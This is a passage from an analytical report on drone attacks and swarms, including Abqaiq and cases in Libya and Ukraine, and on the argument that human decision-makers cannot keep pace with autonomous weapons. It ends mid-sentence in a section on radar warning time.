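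Knights and Hiney put at least as much blame on poor readiness. They found that the defences were not on a wartime footing, and that nobody acted on hints of an attack in local reports and social media posts. Saudi crews on the Yemen front had learned to use human observers to point their radars at small targets, but crews in the north lacked this training. Saudi Arabia also did not receive Kuwait's air-defence data, which might have given it earlier warning. Two drones had flown from Iraq to hit Saudi pumping stations in May, so a low approach from the north was not completely new.

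### Too slow, or too late to see?

CSIS estimates that the defenders at Abqaiq had no more than two minutes' warning, and the Washington Institute estimates two to three. Duitsman calculates 133 seconds, assuming detection at 10 km and a drone speed of 75 metres per second. At the panel's lower speeds, it would be about three minutes. In that time a crew would have had to recognise the drones, make sure they weren't a civilian aircraft, and aim. Justin Bronk of RUSI told CNN that Skyguard covers only a small area and that several targets from different directions can overwhelm it, so even a fast crew might have failed to stop the attack.

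Faster decisions at the guns would not have helped a crew that did not know an attack was coming. The two or three minutes were only the end of a long flight. If the American flight data is right, at least one drone passed a point inside Saudi Arabia about an hour before it reached Abqaiq. A working radar in the right place, or even a trained observer with a telephone, could have given the crew most of an hour's warning instead of three minutes.

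The panel's timings also suggest that the crews had more than three minutes. The first missile hit Khurais ten minutes before the first drone hit Abqaiq, so a call from Khurais could have warned Abqaiq before the drones arrived. The attack on Abqaiq lasted nine minutes. Unless most of the drones hit at the start, the crews had more time to react to the later ones than any estimate of the warning time suggests. There is no public record of what the crews saw, whether they had permission to fire or whether they tried. If they did nothing for nine minutes, poor preparation is a more likely reason than slow reflexes.

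The radar's direction, the low flight and the blocked view were problems of detection, and the unused Patriot may have been one too. The ignored reports and weak training were human failures, but they happened over hours and months. The speed of human reactions would have mattered only in the last few minutes, and only if the short-range radars had picked up the drones, which nobody has shown. An automatic gun could have fired sooner than a person, but its radar would still have had to find the target, and someone would have had to switch it on.

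### How much did the weapons decide?

This attack is often called a swarm too, for example in the South China Morning Post's *How did attack breach Saudi Arabia’s state-of-the-art missile defences?* (2019). There is no public evidence that the drones exchanged information in flight. The panel documented parts from the engine, fuel system, steering and motion sensors, and reported no radio link between drones. Its findings don't rule out such a link, because it could not inspect the guidance systems.

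The damage also suggests, though not conclusively, that the drones flew separate preset routes. Drones hit three tanks twice each and left two others untouched. A swarm that divided up its targets in flight could have sent the second drone to an untouched tank. If some drones crashed on the way, as the panel thought, the others did not take over their targets. However, the planners may have wanted to hit some tanks twice.

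People almost certainly chose the targets. The weapons hit consistent points on a few types of equipment that the plants could not work without. The Lowy Institute argued that this required expertise in the oil industry and intelligence about the Saudi plants. The panel inferred from the accuracy that the guidance was better than any it had previously seen in Houthi weapons. Better guidance brings a weapon closer to the point someone has chosen, and no source has produced evidence that AI chose any of the targets.

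The last human decision probably came at launch, perhaps two or three hours before the drones hit. Trevithick doubted that the Houthis had the data links to receive video from so far away, and without those links they would also have had trouble steering a drone there. Iran may have had better links, so remote control remains possible, but drones can hit fixed buildings without it. The simplest explanation is a mass attack along preset routes.

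## Have drones that coordinate with each other been used in combat?

Drones that coordinate with each other have probably been used in combat, but only in small groups. The best evidence comes from Ukraine, where a local company's software lets a few drones determine among themselves which one will bomb a trench and when, after a person assigns them an area and orders the attack. In the other attacks that people have called combat swarms, there is either no sign that the drones coordinated or too little evidence to tell.

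Six cases come up most often. Much of the evidence about them comes from people who flew, made or sold the drones.

| Case | Exchange in flight? | Mutual dependence? | Who or what chose the target? | Last human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020: Turkish Kargu-2 drones | None reported | None reported | Disputed, possibly the machine | Disputed: at launch or just before impact |
| Gaza, 2021: small Israeli drones | Implied, no details | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
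| Ukraine, since 2024: drones with Swarmer software | Yes | Yes | A person, at least by setting the zone | The command to engage |
| Russia, June 2025: Operation Spiderweb | None reported | None reported | A person, with software as a backup | Just before impact, or when the link failed |
| Ukraine: Russian V2U drones | By sight only | Yes | Unclear | Unclear, perhaps at launch |
| Kyiv, September 2026: Russian drones with mesh radios | Yes | Only for the radio link | A person | Just before impact |

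### Libya, 2020

In spring 2020 the government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, drove back the forces of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, described the retreat in a few sentences of a 548-page report. It said that drones "hunted down" supply convoys and retreating troops. The drones it listed were uncrewed combat aircraft, "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and other loitering munitions, which can circle before diving at a target. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

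The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter with an explosive charge, made by the Turkish company STM. It can fly by itself or under manual control, and STM designed it for use against people, according to legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu's article *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute, 2021).

The panel's wording set off a debate about whether a robot had killed a person on its own for the first time. The text does not establish that one had. It joins the types of drone with "or", so it is unclear which of them attacked whom. The phrase about programming describes what the weapons could do, and the passage gives no date, place or casualties for any attack by a Kargu-2. (A separate list of arms transfers gives 27 May 2020 as the date the panel identified the drone in Libya.) Nasu also points out that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone while operating without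 supervision.

Even if a Kargu-2 did attack without a link, it is unclear how much it did by itself. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* says that a drone able to carry out every step of an attack and tell many kinds of target apart would fit most definitions of an autonomous weapon, while one that only locked on to an object and tracked it by camera would be closer to a heat-seeking missile. UNIDIR guessed that the Kargu-2 fell somewhere between the two, and noted that witnesses on the ground could not have told the difference because an autonomous drone looks just like a remotely piloted one.

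The Turkish side denied the story. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator has to press a button to attack and can cancel at any time, according to The EurAsian Times. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes the Turkish official İsmail Demir as saying that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. Demir's answer doesn't fully address the panel's account, which described an offensive by Libyan forces with Turkish advisers. Both men had an interest in the matter, but the panel published too little to prove them wrong.

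Libya is a poor example of a swarm, whoever is right. The dispute is about whether a machine chose the target, which could also be disputed with a single drone. The panel's account of the fighting does not mention drones exchanging data. STM now advertises a swarm system in which its drones share target data and divide up tasks without a central command, but there is no evidence that anyone used it in Libya.

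### Gaza, 2021

In 2021 Israeli military officials told local media that they had used a swarm of small drones to locate, identify and attack militants in Gaza, but gave few other details. The Straits Times calls this the first combat drone swarm and says it was used to track down Hamas groups firing rockets, but adds that it is unclear how the drones communicated.

According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, the army has apparently not talked about swarming since, and it declined the newspaper's request for comment in 2025. Some drone experts took the silence as a sign of problems with the technology. Secrecy could explain it equally well, although the officials had been willing to announce the swarm in the first place.

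The Israeli military's description of its drones as a "swarm" deserves some weight because it flew them. After the attack on the Russian bases in Syria, the word came mostly from headline writers. Still, an officer could easily call several drones a swarm when one person was directing them all through an app. Nobody outside the Israeli military can tell whether these drones coordinated with each other without knowing whether any drone's actions depended on another's.

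### One scout and two bombers

Far more detail is available about Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company whose software runs on drones from different manufacturers. Ukrainian forces first used the software to lay mines, and later to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. The Wall Street Journal's account relies mainly on the company's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, and a senior Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the software more than a hundred times by 2025.

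The officer usually flies three drones: one for reconnaissance and two that carry small bombs. In a common operation against a Russian trench, the operator tells the drones which area to search and gives the order to attack. The scout plans a route, and the bombers follow it. The drones then determine among themselves which one will release its bombs, and when. If one runs low on battery, the others adjust.

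This is a very small swarm by the first two of the four questions, because the drones exchange information and each bomber's actions depend on the other's.

The last human decision is harder to identify. The Journal reports that the operator gives "the command to engage when it is spotted", where "it" is the enemy position. The operator may look at the scout's video, recognise a trench and order the attack, which would put a person in the loop. Or the operator may tell the drones at the start to attack whatever position they find, which would delegate the decision in advance and leave software to recognise the trench.

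Swarmer's statements favour the first reading. The company told the Journal that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger. In May 2026 its American chief executive, Alex Fink, described two ways of working to AFP (published in The Standard as *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*). In one, the drones fly to an area on their own and human pilots take over for the attack. In the other, operators select the targets and the drones carry out the strikes. Fink said the technology could not yet be trusted to judge whether a target is valid. A company would want to say this in public, but his account also matches the modest tasks that the officer described.

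For the officer, the main benefit was needing fewer people. A planner, a drone operator and a navigator run one of these missions, which he said would take nine people without the software. That is a large saving for an army with fewer soldiers than its enemy, but three people for three drones is still one person per drone. Kupriienko said that one pilot can work with many drones. The officer's figures do not show how many, and experiments on operators are a better guide.

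Other units had flown as many as eight drones together in combat. The company had tested 25 and was preparing a test of more than 100. The officer also described an early fault in which the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded the network, a problem that is harder to avoid with larger groups. The software makes each drone more expensive, which matters to an army that loses so many.

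A second Ukrainian system, Pasika ("apiary"), keeps a person even more clearly in charge. Made by the Lviv company Sine Engineering, it lets first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot normally steers by live video, fly themselves to an area. They circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator tells them to strike targets he has identified. A National Guard operator told The Economist, in an article reprinted by The Straits Times, that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for individual drones to stop.

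That case shows that a strike can be fast even when a person makes the decision. Drones already circling overhead can strike soon after the operator gives the order because they have already flown to the area.

### Operation Spiderweb, June 2025

On 1 June 2025, trucks carrying wooden sheds parked near several Russian air bases. Ukrainian agents had hired the drivers, who did not know what they were carrying. The sheds' roofs opened and 117 quadcopters, each with a payload of a little over 3 kg, flew towards Russia's long-range bombers.

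Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* reports that Ukrainian operators piloted the drones remotely. If the signal lagged or jamming cut it off, software on the drone took over. Its developers had trained it on pictures of long-range bombers to recognise the best places to hit them. When the camera view matched, the drone accelerated into the aircraft.

Ukraine's security service claims that the drones hit 41 aircraft, while by more conservative counts they destroyed at least a dozen bombers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first may include aircraft that were damaged but not destroyed, as well as aircraft other than bombers.

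Scientific American puts the operation a step above a mass launch because the drones could fly without continuous steering and identify targets by themselves. Those abilities affect who or what chooses the target, but they do not make the drones coordinate. No account describes one drone passing information to another or changing its target because of what another had done. The public descriptions include nothing that would have stopped two drones from diving at the same bomber if both had lost their links near it.

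*Drone Swarms: Where Tactics End and Strategy Begins* (Veselov, 2026), an analysis for the Ukrainian news site Militarnyi, reaches the same conclusion. Veselov credits the result to the 18 months of preparation: the choice of targets, the smuggling, the deception and the timing. Spiderweb was a mass attack in which people did nearly all the coordination beforehand and then flew the drones.

The backup software does raise a problem of control, though. As long as the link worked, a pilot could call off an attack until just before impact. Once the link failed, no one could intervene, and the drone picked its own aim point from a category that people had chosen. A defender who jams drones like these may therefore reduce human control over them without stopping them. It is not clear how many of the 117 drones finished their flights under the backup software.

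### Russian drones that take turns

Russia's V2U attack drones coordinate by camera instead of radio, and their wing colours set the order of attack. A red drone might attack the most important target and an orange one the next, but if the red one misses its target, the orange one switches to that target.

That is clearly mutual dependence. It is debatable whether the drones also exchange information, since the red drone sends nothing and information passes only from the front of the line to the back. But a drone that sees the one ahead miss gets the same information as it would from a short radio message, so it seems fair to count the V2U as a simple swarm if it works as described. The public description covers the method but no particular attack, so there is no way to judge how often it has worked or how often a drone has lost sight of the one ahead and attacked out of turn. It is also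 unclear whether people assign the drones particular targets or only types of target.

An article in the Russian defence ministry's journal, *Military Thought*, makes a much bigger claim. It describes "autonomous swarm groups" of Geran-2 one-way attack drones whose software assigns some to scout, some to act as decoys and some to strike. According to TASS's July 2026 summary of the article, *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses*, groups of 20 to 30 of these drones overloaded Ukrainian air defences by 300 to 400% in February 2026.

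The summary gives no location and does not explain the percentage. If it means that four or five times as many drones arrived as the defenders could engage at once, the defenders could engage only about four to seven. Any 20 to 30 drones arriving together would then have saturated them, whether or not the drones communicated with each other. So even if the figure is right, it is not evidence of a swarm.

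Veselov finds that Russia's long-range drones generally follow assigned routes, and finds no public evidence that hundreds of them reassign targets among themselves after losses. He allows that some decoys may act as radio relays. This does not rule out a few groups of 20 with better software, but that claim comes from a ministry with an obvious reason to make its weapons look advanced, and the ministry has not identified an attack that outsiders could check. AI may also help Russia plan its raids, but that kind of coordination ends when the drones take off.

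### Networks that gave pilots more control

There is much better evidence that Russia has connected some of its long-range drones by radio. The result was more human control, not less.

A drone of this type normally flies a preset route that nobody can change after launch. Russian forces had used Starlink satellite terminals to control some of them remotely until SpaceX, which runs Starlink, blocked the unauthorised terminals in early February 2026. Russia then turned to mesh radios, according to *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) in the Kyiv Independent. The pilot's commands start at a ground station near the front, or near Ukraine's border with Russia or Belarus, and pass from drone to drone deep into Ukraine. Live video travels back along the network, so the pilot can steer using the drone's camera.

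Michael Bohnert, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, considers the basic technology 15 years old. The hard part is making it work over long distances while everything is moving.

On 29 September 2026 Russian forces released video of a strike on the Inkom business centre in Kyiv. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, said a jet-powered Geran-5 hit the building while a second jet-powered drone circled above at nearly three kilometres. He said the second drone relayed the signal to the first, filmed the attack and sent the pictures back at once.

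These two drones are better described as remotely controlled over a very long radio link than as a swarm. They meet a loose definition of a swarm because they exchanged data, and the pilot might have lost contact with the first without the second. But nobody has reported that either drone changed its behaviour in response to the other, and the account is consistent with people having planned for one to relay and the other to strike. The pilot made the last human decision in the final moments of the flight, rather than at launch as with a preset route.

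This did not make the drones less dangerous to people in Kyiv. A source in Ukraine's defence ministry told Moroziuk that the drones now operate essentially like FPV drones, which hunt for individual targets near the front. A pilot with live video can search the city for other targets, while a preset drone can only hit the place a planner chose.

### How much swarming has there been?

Analysts cited by The Wall Street Journal in 2025 said Ukraine's attacks with Swarmer software were the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat. In July 2026 RUSI wrote that swarms had not been used on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields, which does not contradict the earlier report.

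A unit that sends out three drones together a hundred times is using them routinely, but not on a scale that matters to a front hundreds of kilometres long. Robert Tollast, who wrote the RUSI commentary, had told the Journal in 2025 that the Ukrainian operations fell short of what many would consider a full swarm, which could mean hundreds of drones moving together and reacting by themselves. He added that even a small amount of autonomous teamwork would be impressive. His 2026 verdict is consistent with those remarks, and he did not suggest that the earlier attacks had never happened.

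Ukrainian officials were similarly cautious in May 2026. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told AFP that drone swarms were in the testing phase, though he said there was a lot he could not discuss. Andrii Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, said that the projects were growing but not large-scale, and that mass deployment was possible in the coming years. An officer of the 412th brigade, which would presumably be among the first units to receive swarms, said that soldiers had been waiting for the technology for a very long time. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law sells drone autonomy software that competes with swarms, called them "totally overhyped", and others share his view.

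In its first-quarter results, Swarmer (2026) stated that its software had supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024, but it did not say how many involved more than one drone. The total is roughly 130 missions a day, and about a thousand times what the officer reported for his unit. If most of those had been swarm missions, Tsvok could hardly have spoken of a testing phase. The likeliest explanation is that a large majority used only one drone, or that "supported" covers something less than an attack by coordinating drones.

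The company's revenue also seems low for a technology in great demand. Revenue for the quarter was $20,325, down from $110,704 a year earlier, and the company expected no more money from what had been its largest customer in Ukraine. In its third-quarter results, Swarmer (2026) reported revenue of $25,554, repeated the figure of more than 100,000 missions, and announced plans to buy a maker of ground robots. Revenue is an imperfect measure of use, because an army can keep using software it already has. The company had also won a $2.8 million contract for more than 16,000 licences, mainly for bomber drones, at no more than $175 each. That contract could considerably increase the use of coordinated drones if the licensed drones fly in groups, but a licence does not oblige anyone to fly them that way.

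There are a few hints of larger swarms. Auterion, an American company, has supplied tens of thousands of AI kits for drones to Ukraine, and its Nemyx software lets one drone take over the target of another that is lost. The Straits Times wrote that Ukrainian forces might already be using this feature. It also mentioned Russian commentators who, on 13 March 2026, described strikes by 300 to 400 Ukrainian drones on a narrow stretch of front, and suggested that swarms may have played a role. The number of drones alone is not evidence that they coordinated. Five months later, Veselov wrote that coordinating three, eight or even 25 drones was significant but still far from coordinating hundreds, and judged that neither side had crossed that threshold at scale.

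There is also little sign on the Ukrainian side of machines that choose their own targets, which is a separate matter from coordination. CSIS found that no systems on the Ukrainian battlefield independently find, select and engage targets, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (April 2026). That definition is strict enough to exclude Spiderweb's drones, whose software could aim at a bomber by itself, but only after people had brought the drone to the airfield. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September that both countries had deployed drones that can use AI to recognise targets and guide themselves to them, and considered a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones plausible within a few years.

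So far, AI has done more for drones that fly alone than for drones that coordinate. CSIS reported that software which steers an FPV drone on the last stretch to its target raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. With this software, a unit that used to need eight or nine drones often needs only one or two, which weakens one of the reasons for sending a group.

The most recent official description of Ukrainian group control is about deliveries. In November 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *Multi-drone control* (2026) that it was working to expand a system that one assault battalion already used to carry cargo to the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without GPS. They all appear on a single screen, and the operator switches between them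 with a click and flies each one by hand for the final minutes. The battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. Nothing in the description suggests that the drones respond to each other in flight, so this is one operator controlling several drones and not a swarm.

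## What is the argument that people cannot keep pace?

The argument is that machines will attack so fast, and in such numbers, that people will be unable to respond in time and will have to let other machines respond for them. Military writers made this argument well before the attacks in Syria and Saudi Arabia, based mostly on how they expected weapons to develop. They disagree about how much control people would have to give up. Some think people will be too slow to approve each shot at an incoming drone, while others expect machines to make most of the decisions in a war.

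### From Adams to "hyperwar"

An early version of the argument appeared in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, Adams (2001) argued that weapons were becoming too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct. The article was a forecast, and the journal republished it in 2011.

The idea is best known as "hyperwar". John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of the AI company SparkCognition, used the term in "On Hyperwar", a 2017 article in the US Naval Institute's magazine Proceedings. They illustrated it with imagined scenes from future battles. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) describes hyperwar as swarms of autonomous weapons fighting in real time and independently of human decisions, on land, at sea, in the air, in space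 and in cyberspace.

In another article, for the magazine Force India, Husain and Allen expected "the minimization of human decision-making in the vast majority of processes" that war requires. This prediction does not specify which decisions people would lose. War involves an enormous number of small decisions, such as which way a drone should turn, so people could hand over nearly all decisions and still make the few that matter most.

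According to a summary by the research company NSI (2021) of a talk they gave in December 2021, Allen and Husain also expected the observe-orient-decide-act cycle to speed up until it took almost no time. But a drone with an instant decision cycle still has to fly to its target, which can take half an hour or more. The forecast is more plausible for cyberattacks, where little has to travel except data. Imagined battles can make an idea clear, but they aren't evidence that it will happen. Husain's company also sold the kind of technology the idea calls for.

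### The Chinese "singularity"

Some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, had reached a similar view by 2017. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a review of Chinese-language sources, found that they anticipated a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which the human mind can no longer keep up with the speed of decisions and combat. They expected that machines would then do most of the fighting. People would stop taking part in each combat decision but would remain planners and commanders with the final authority.

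Kania did not present this as Chinese policy. She found no official AI strategy for the armed forces, and officers probably disagreed. She thought some of the enthusiasm might be irrational, though other Chinese writers warned that AI was not all-powerful. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* describes strategists who expect the advantage to go to whichever side best combines human creativity with machine calculation.

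Much of the Chinese interest came from AlphaGo, a program that beat Lee Sedol, a leading player of the board game Go, in 2016. The Chinese armed forces held high-level seminars about the match, and one commentary compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. But the match is weak evidence about speed, because Go players take turns and can both see the whole board. AlphaGo won by finding better moves, not by moving before Lee could react.

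The Chinese writings do not independently confirm the American ones, because the Chinese writers had closely studied American plans. Those plans included Deep Green, a Pentagon research project from the mid-2000s meant to help commanders decide faster than their enemies.

### A hundred drones and a lawyer

General John Murray, then head of the US Army's Futures Command, applied the argument to drone swarms. He described small drones that stay in sync by communicating with each other, and asked his interviewer to imagine them carrying lethal weapons. "There is no human who will be able to keep up with that," he said, according to Warrior Maven's *Army, DoD consider non-lethal use of autonomous weapons to defend drone swarms*.

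Murray was more specific at a 2021 conference on the law of war, which Breaking Defense reported. He imagined a hundred or more drones flying low and jamming American sensors, so that the defenders detect them only at the last moment. He asked whether a person could work out which ones to engage first and then make a hundred separate decisions. He also asked whether a person needs to be in the loop when the target is uncrewed. He pointed out that some defences, such as the C-RAM gun that protects bases from rockets and mortar bombs, already fire automatically at targets that meet preset criteria.

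Asia Times concluded from the same event that the rules on human control might need to be relaxed. Murray himself took a narrower position, that a person must take part in any decision to use lethal force against another person, and he thought this was well within existing policy.

Murray also made a much larger claim at the conference. As a commander in Afghanistan, he had discussed life-and-death decisions around a map with his staff, including a lawyer, but he said commanders in a future war would not have 30 seconds for that. This claim is about commanders choosing whom to attack, so the example of a hundred incoming drones is not evidence for it. Neither Murray nor the speakers who followed him offered a solution.

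### What the US commission wrote

The most official statement of the argument comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. In the executive summary of its 2021 *Final Report*, the commission wrote that "human operators will not be able to keep up with or defend against" drone swarms, missile attacks, or AI-enabled cyberattacks or disinformation without help from AI.

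The commission claimed only that people without help from AI cannot keep pace, so its claim would support software that helps a crew find drones on a radar screen as much as it would support a gun that fires by itself.

The commission also listed the attacks as alternatives, joined by "or". It did not describe one AI system coordinating a cyberattack, a drone swarm and a missile salvo as a single operation, an idea much closer to Allen and Husain's hyperwar. The summary of another NSCAI chapter, *AI and Warfare*, predicts that AI will transform war in every domain, from undersea to outer space. But the links between domains that it discusses are mainly ones the commission wanted American forces to build.

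The executive summary does not mention the attacks in Syria or Saudi Arabia. The four judgments on autonomous weapons in NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* mention Syria only as a place where Russia had used ground robots that performed poorly. In a January 2021 draft, NSCAI listed five AI-related threats to the United States: disinformation, data harvesting, cyberattacks, attacks on AI systems and engineered biology. It did not list drone swarms. The draft did cite a past cyberattack, the 2017 NotPetya malware, which caused billions of dollars in damage.

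The commission's warning about drone swarms was a forecast. The executive summary described the uses of AI-enabled attacks up to then as "limited". Readers who cite the two attacks to support the warning are adding evidence that the commission did not use in those passages.

### The argument in steps

None of these authors sets out the whole argument formally. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Attacks will involve many fast machines that coordinate with each other, possibly in several domains at once.
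2. The decision time, between detecting a threat and the last moment at which a response can still work, will fall below what people need.
3. Only machines can respond in that time.
4. Defenders must therefore let machines respond without waiting for a person.
5. Rivals face the same pressure and will do the same, which will make the next attacks faster still.

The speed of an attack alone doesn't show that defenders must delegate to machines. A machine that fires in time may fire at the wrong thing, so the conclusion also depends on its mistakes doing less harm than the attack would. It also depends on defenders having no other way to get more time. At Abqaiq, a working radar in the right place might have given the crews most of an hour.

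It also treats people and machines as alternatives, although they usually work together. In exercises in autumn 2020, the US Army used AI to find possible targets in satellite images and pass them to artillery. Murray said this took tens of seconds instead of tens of minutes, and a person still approved each order before it reached the guns. The software saved far more time than the approval can have taken. A fully automatic system would be even faster, but a defender only has to respond in time to stop the attack.

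### Three conclusions

Writers use "people cannot keep pace" to mean at least three things:

- People cannot aim and fire by hand.
- People cannot approve each engagement.
- People cannot decide on war and escalation.

It is well established that people cannot aim by hand fast enough to stop some threats, and armed forces accepted this long ago. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) points out that the US Navy has for decades used the Phalanx gun, which can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself.

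Whether people can approve each shot in time depends on how many drones attack and how many people share the work. If one person needs five seconds per approval, the 13 drones in Syria would have taken about a minute, and Murray's hundred would take more than eight minutes. Ten people could approve a hundred shots in 50 seconds if software divided the drones among them. One approval can also cover a whole group of drones. The claim that people cannot keep pace is therefore probably true of only some attacks.

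Decisions about war and escalation usually allow more time than decisions about whether to shoot down a drone. The crews at Abqaiq had perhaps two or three minutes to shoot. Four days later, the Saudi government was showing wreckage to reporters and still had not said where the weapons came from. A government that lets a gun fire automatically at drones over its own base can still have people decide whether to bomb the country that sent them.

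Evidence that gunners are too slow therefore does not show that governments are too slow. For the argument to extend to governments, either leaders must have as little time as gunners, or what the machines do in the first minutes must leave leaders no real choice. The commission took the second possibility seriously and warned that AI would probably leave less time for de-escalation, but that claim needs its own evidence.

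Some strategists extend the argument to senior command. Common Dreams' *Robot Generals* (2020), a critical account of such plans, reports their reasoning that sensors will produce more information than people can follow, and that battles that once took weeks may take hours or even minutes. But *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* quotes US Marine Corps doctrine that a military decision is "not merely a mathematical computation", because a commander also has to recognise what the problem is and devise a practical solution.

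The commission also thought that people should make some decisions even when time is short. Leaders might have only minutes to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack, but the commission recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that it press Russia and China to make the same commitment.

### Deciding before the attack

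The main reply to the argument is that people can make their decision before the attack starts. Suppose the crew at an air base allows its gun to fire, for the next six hours, at any small aircraft that approaches below 300 metres without a friendly identification signal. If a hundred drones then arrive within a minute, the gun can start firing immediately, because the crew made the decision hours earlier, when it had time to ask a lawyer about it.

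The commission made the general case for delegating in advance like this. It argued that once a person has authorised an attack on a target or a group of targets, a machine can carry out the remaining steps and the person is still accountable. It called a rule requiring a person to authorise every step "neither realistic nor desirable", and worried that such a rule might push commanders towards cruder, unguided weapons.

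The commission thought some weapons would need more than one authorisation. A weapon that operates for a long time in a city, where the situation changes quickly, may need a person's approval more often than one underwater or in space. The commission also said designers should, where necessary, include points at which the weapon cannot continue until a person has reviewed its status.

A serious weakness of delegating in advance is that the enemy can adapt to the rules. An attacker who guesses the rule at the air base could fly at 400 metres, send cheap decoys to use up the ammunition, or attack while a friendly helicopter with a broken transponder is trying to land. The crew could respond with a broader rule, but that would leave more of the choice to the machine, and the gun would fire at more things that nobody had in mind. Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons*, a reply to the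 commission, objects that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose a specific target.

Rules can go wrong even when no enemy is trying to exploit them. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries in automatic mode killed three American and British pilots by mistake in 2003. Crews may also have less control over the rules than it seems. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a weapon enters service, so its designers would have to anticipate many of the surprises.

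Machines also tend to do badly in unforeseen situations, so the chance of meeting one is a poor reason to let them decide more. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the main risks of AI weapons. A trick that defeats a fixed rule may also work against software that chooses its own response.

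The objection matters more the faster attackers adapt. The crew can rewrite its rules in the morning if attackers change tactics from one night to the next, but if a swarm changes tactics within seconds, the crew can't rewrite them until the attack is over. The drones in Syria and Saudi Arabia seem to have followed preset routes, and the small groups that coordinate in Ukraine adjust to each other only in simple ways, so deciding in advance looks workable against such attacks. A large swarm that tested the defences and reacted to what it found would be much harder to plan for.

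### Which steps can be tested?

Forecasts that people will stop mattering in combat have a poor record. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, found that analysts were predicting as early as the 1960s that human performance would become much less important, and judged that such reports had been exaggerated. The current forecast may still be right, since computers are far more capable now, but the poor record is a good reason to check each step of the argument.

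| Step | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Attacks will involve many fast, coordinated machines | Examine wreckage, software and combat records for signs that drones responded to each other |
| Decision time will fall below what people need | Compare the warning that defenders get with the time that trained crews take |
| Only machines can respond in time | Set people, machines and people with machine help against the same attack, and count wrong shots as well as missed targets |
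| Defenders must delegate | Measure the errors, then judge which ones are acceptable |
| Rivals will do the same | Look at the weapons that they field and the rules that they give their crews |

The evidence for large, coordinated attacks is still thin. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at CNA, an American research organisation, told The Cipher Brief that the components of a swarm existed but had not yet come together. The same article describes a 2022 test in China in which dozens of drones navigated a bamboo forest. Nobody was shooting at them or jamming their signals, so the test shows that drones can avoid obstacles together, but not that they could do so in battle.

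Comparisons between people and machines are easy to get wrong. Murray said that Cold War tank gunners were considered ready for battle if they could tell friendly from enemy vehicles 80% of the time, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8%. The gunners were tested on flash cards, but Murray did not say what the algorithms were tested on. A useful comparison would test both on the same images, including some that an enemy had altered to deceive them. It would also measure how often people approve a wrong recommendation just because it came from a computer.

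Whether defenders must delegate is only partly an empirical question. Tests could show that an automatic gun would stop 20 more drones a year and shoot down one friendly aircraft every ten years, but people would still have to judge whether that is acceptable. They might well accept it for a gun that protects a crowded barracks and reject it for one beside a civilian airport.

The claim about rivals can be partly tested, but so far it rests heavily on what each side suspects of the other. Kania thought China might be less reluctant than the United States to take people out of the loop. The commission judged that Russia and China probably lacked procedures equivalent to the American ones, though it noted that any such procedures were secret. Suspicion alone can speed up an arms race, so the prediction could come true even if both sides at first intended to keep people in control.

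## How much time does a defender have, and what runs out first?

Warning time is the distance at which a defender detects a weapon, divided by the weapon's speed. A crew that detects a drone 10 km away has 200 seconds if the drone flies at 50 metres a second. The claim that people cannot keep pace means that such times are too short for a person to make a decision. But a defence can also fail because the crew never detected the weapon, could not tell it from a friendly aircraft, or had run out of interceptors (the missiles or drones that destroy incoming weapons), and quicker decisions would not solve any of those problems.

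### The radar horizon

The curve of the Earth limits how far away a radar can detect a low-flying weapon. The distance to this radar horizon, in kilometres, is about

4.12 × (√radar height + √target height)

with both heights in metres. (The factor would be 3.57 if radar waves travelled in straight lines, but the atmosphere usually bends them slightly downwards.)

The radar horizon is about 42 km away for a radar 10 m above the ground and a target flying at 50 m. A drone at 51 m/s (184 km/h) covers that distance in about 14 minutes, and a cruise missile at 240 m/s covers it in just under three.

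These are the longest warning times the radar can give. Hills and buildings can hide a weapon for longer, and a small drone may reflect too little energy for the radar to detect it at the horizon. By most estimates, the crews at Abqaiq had only two or three minutes.

Raising the radar helps a lot:

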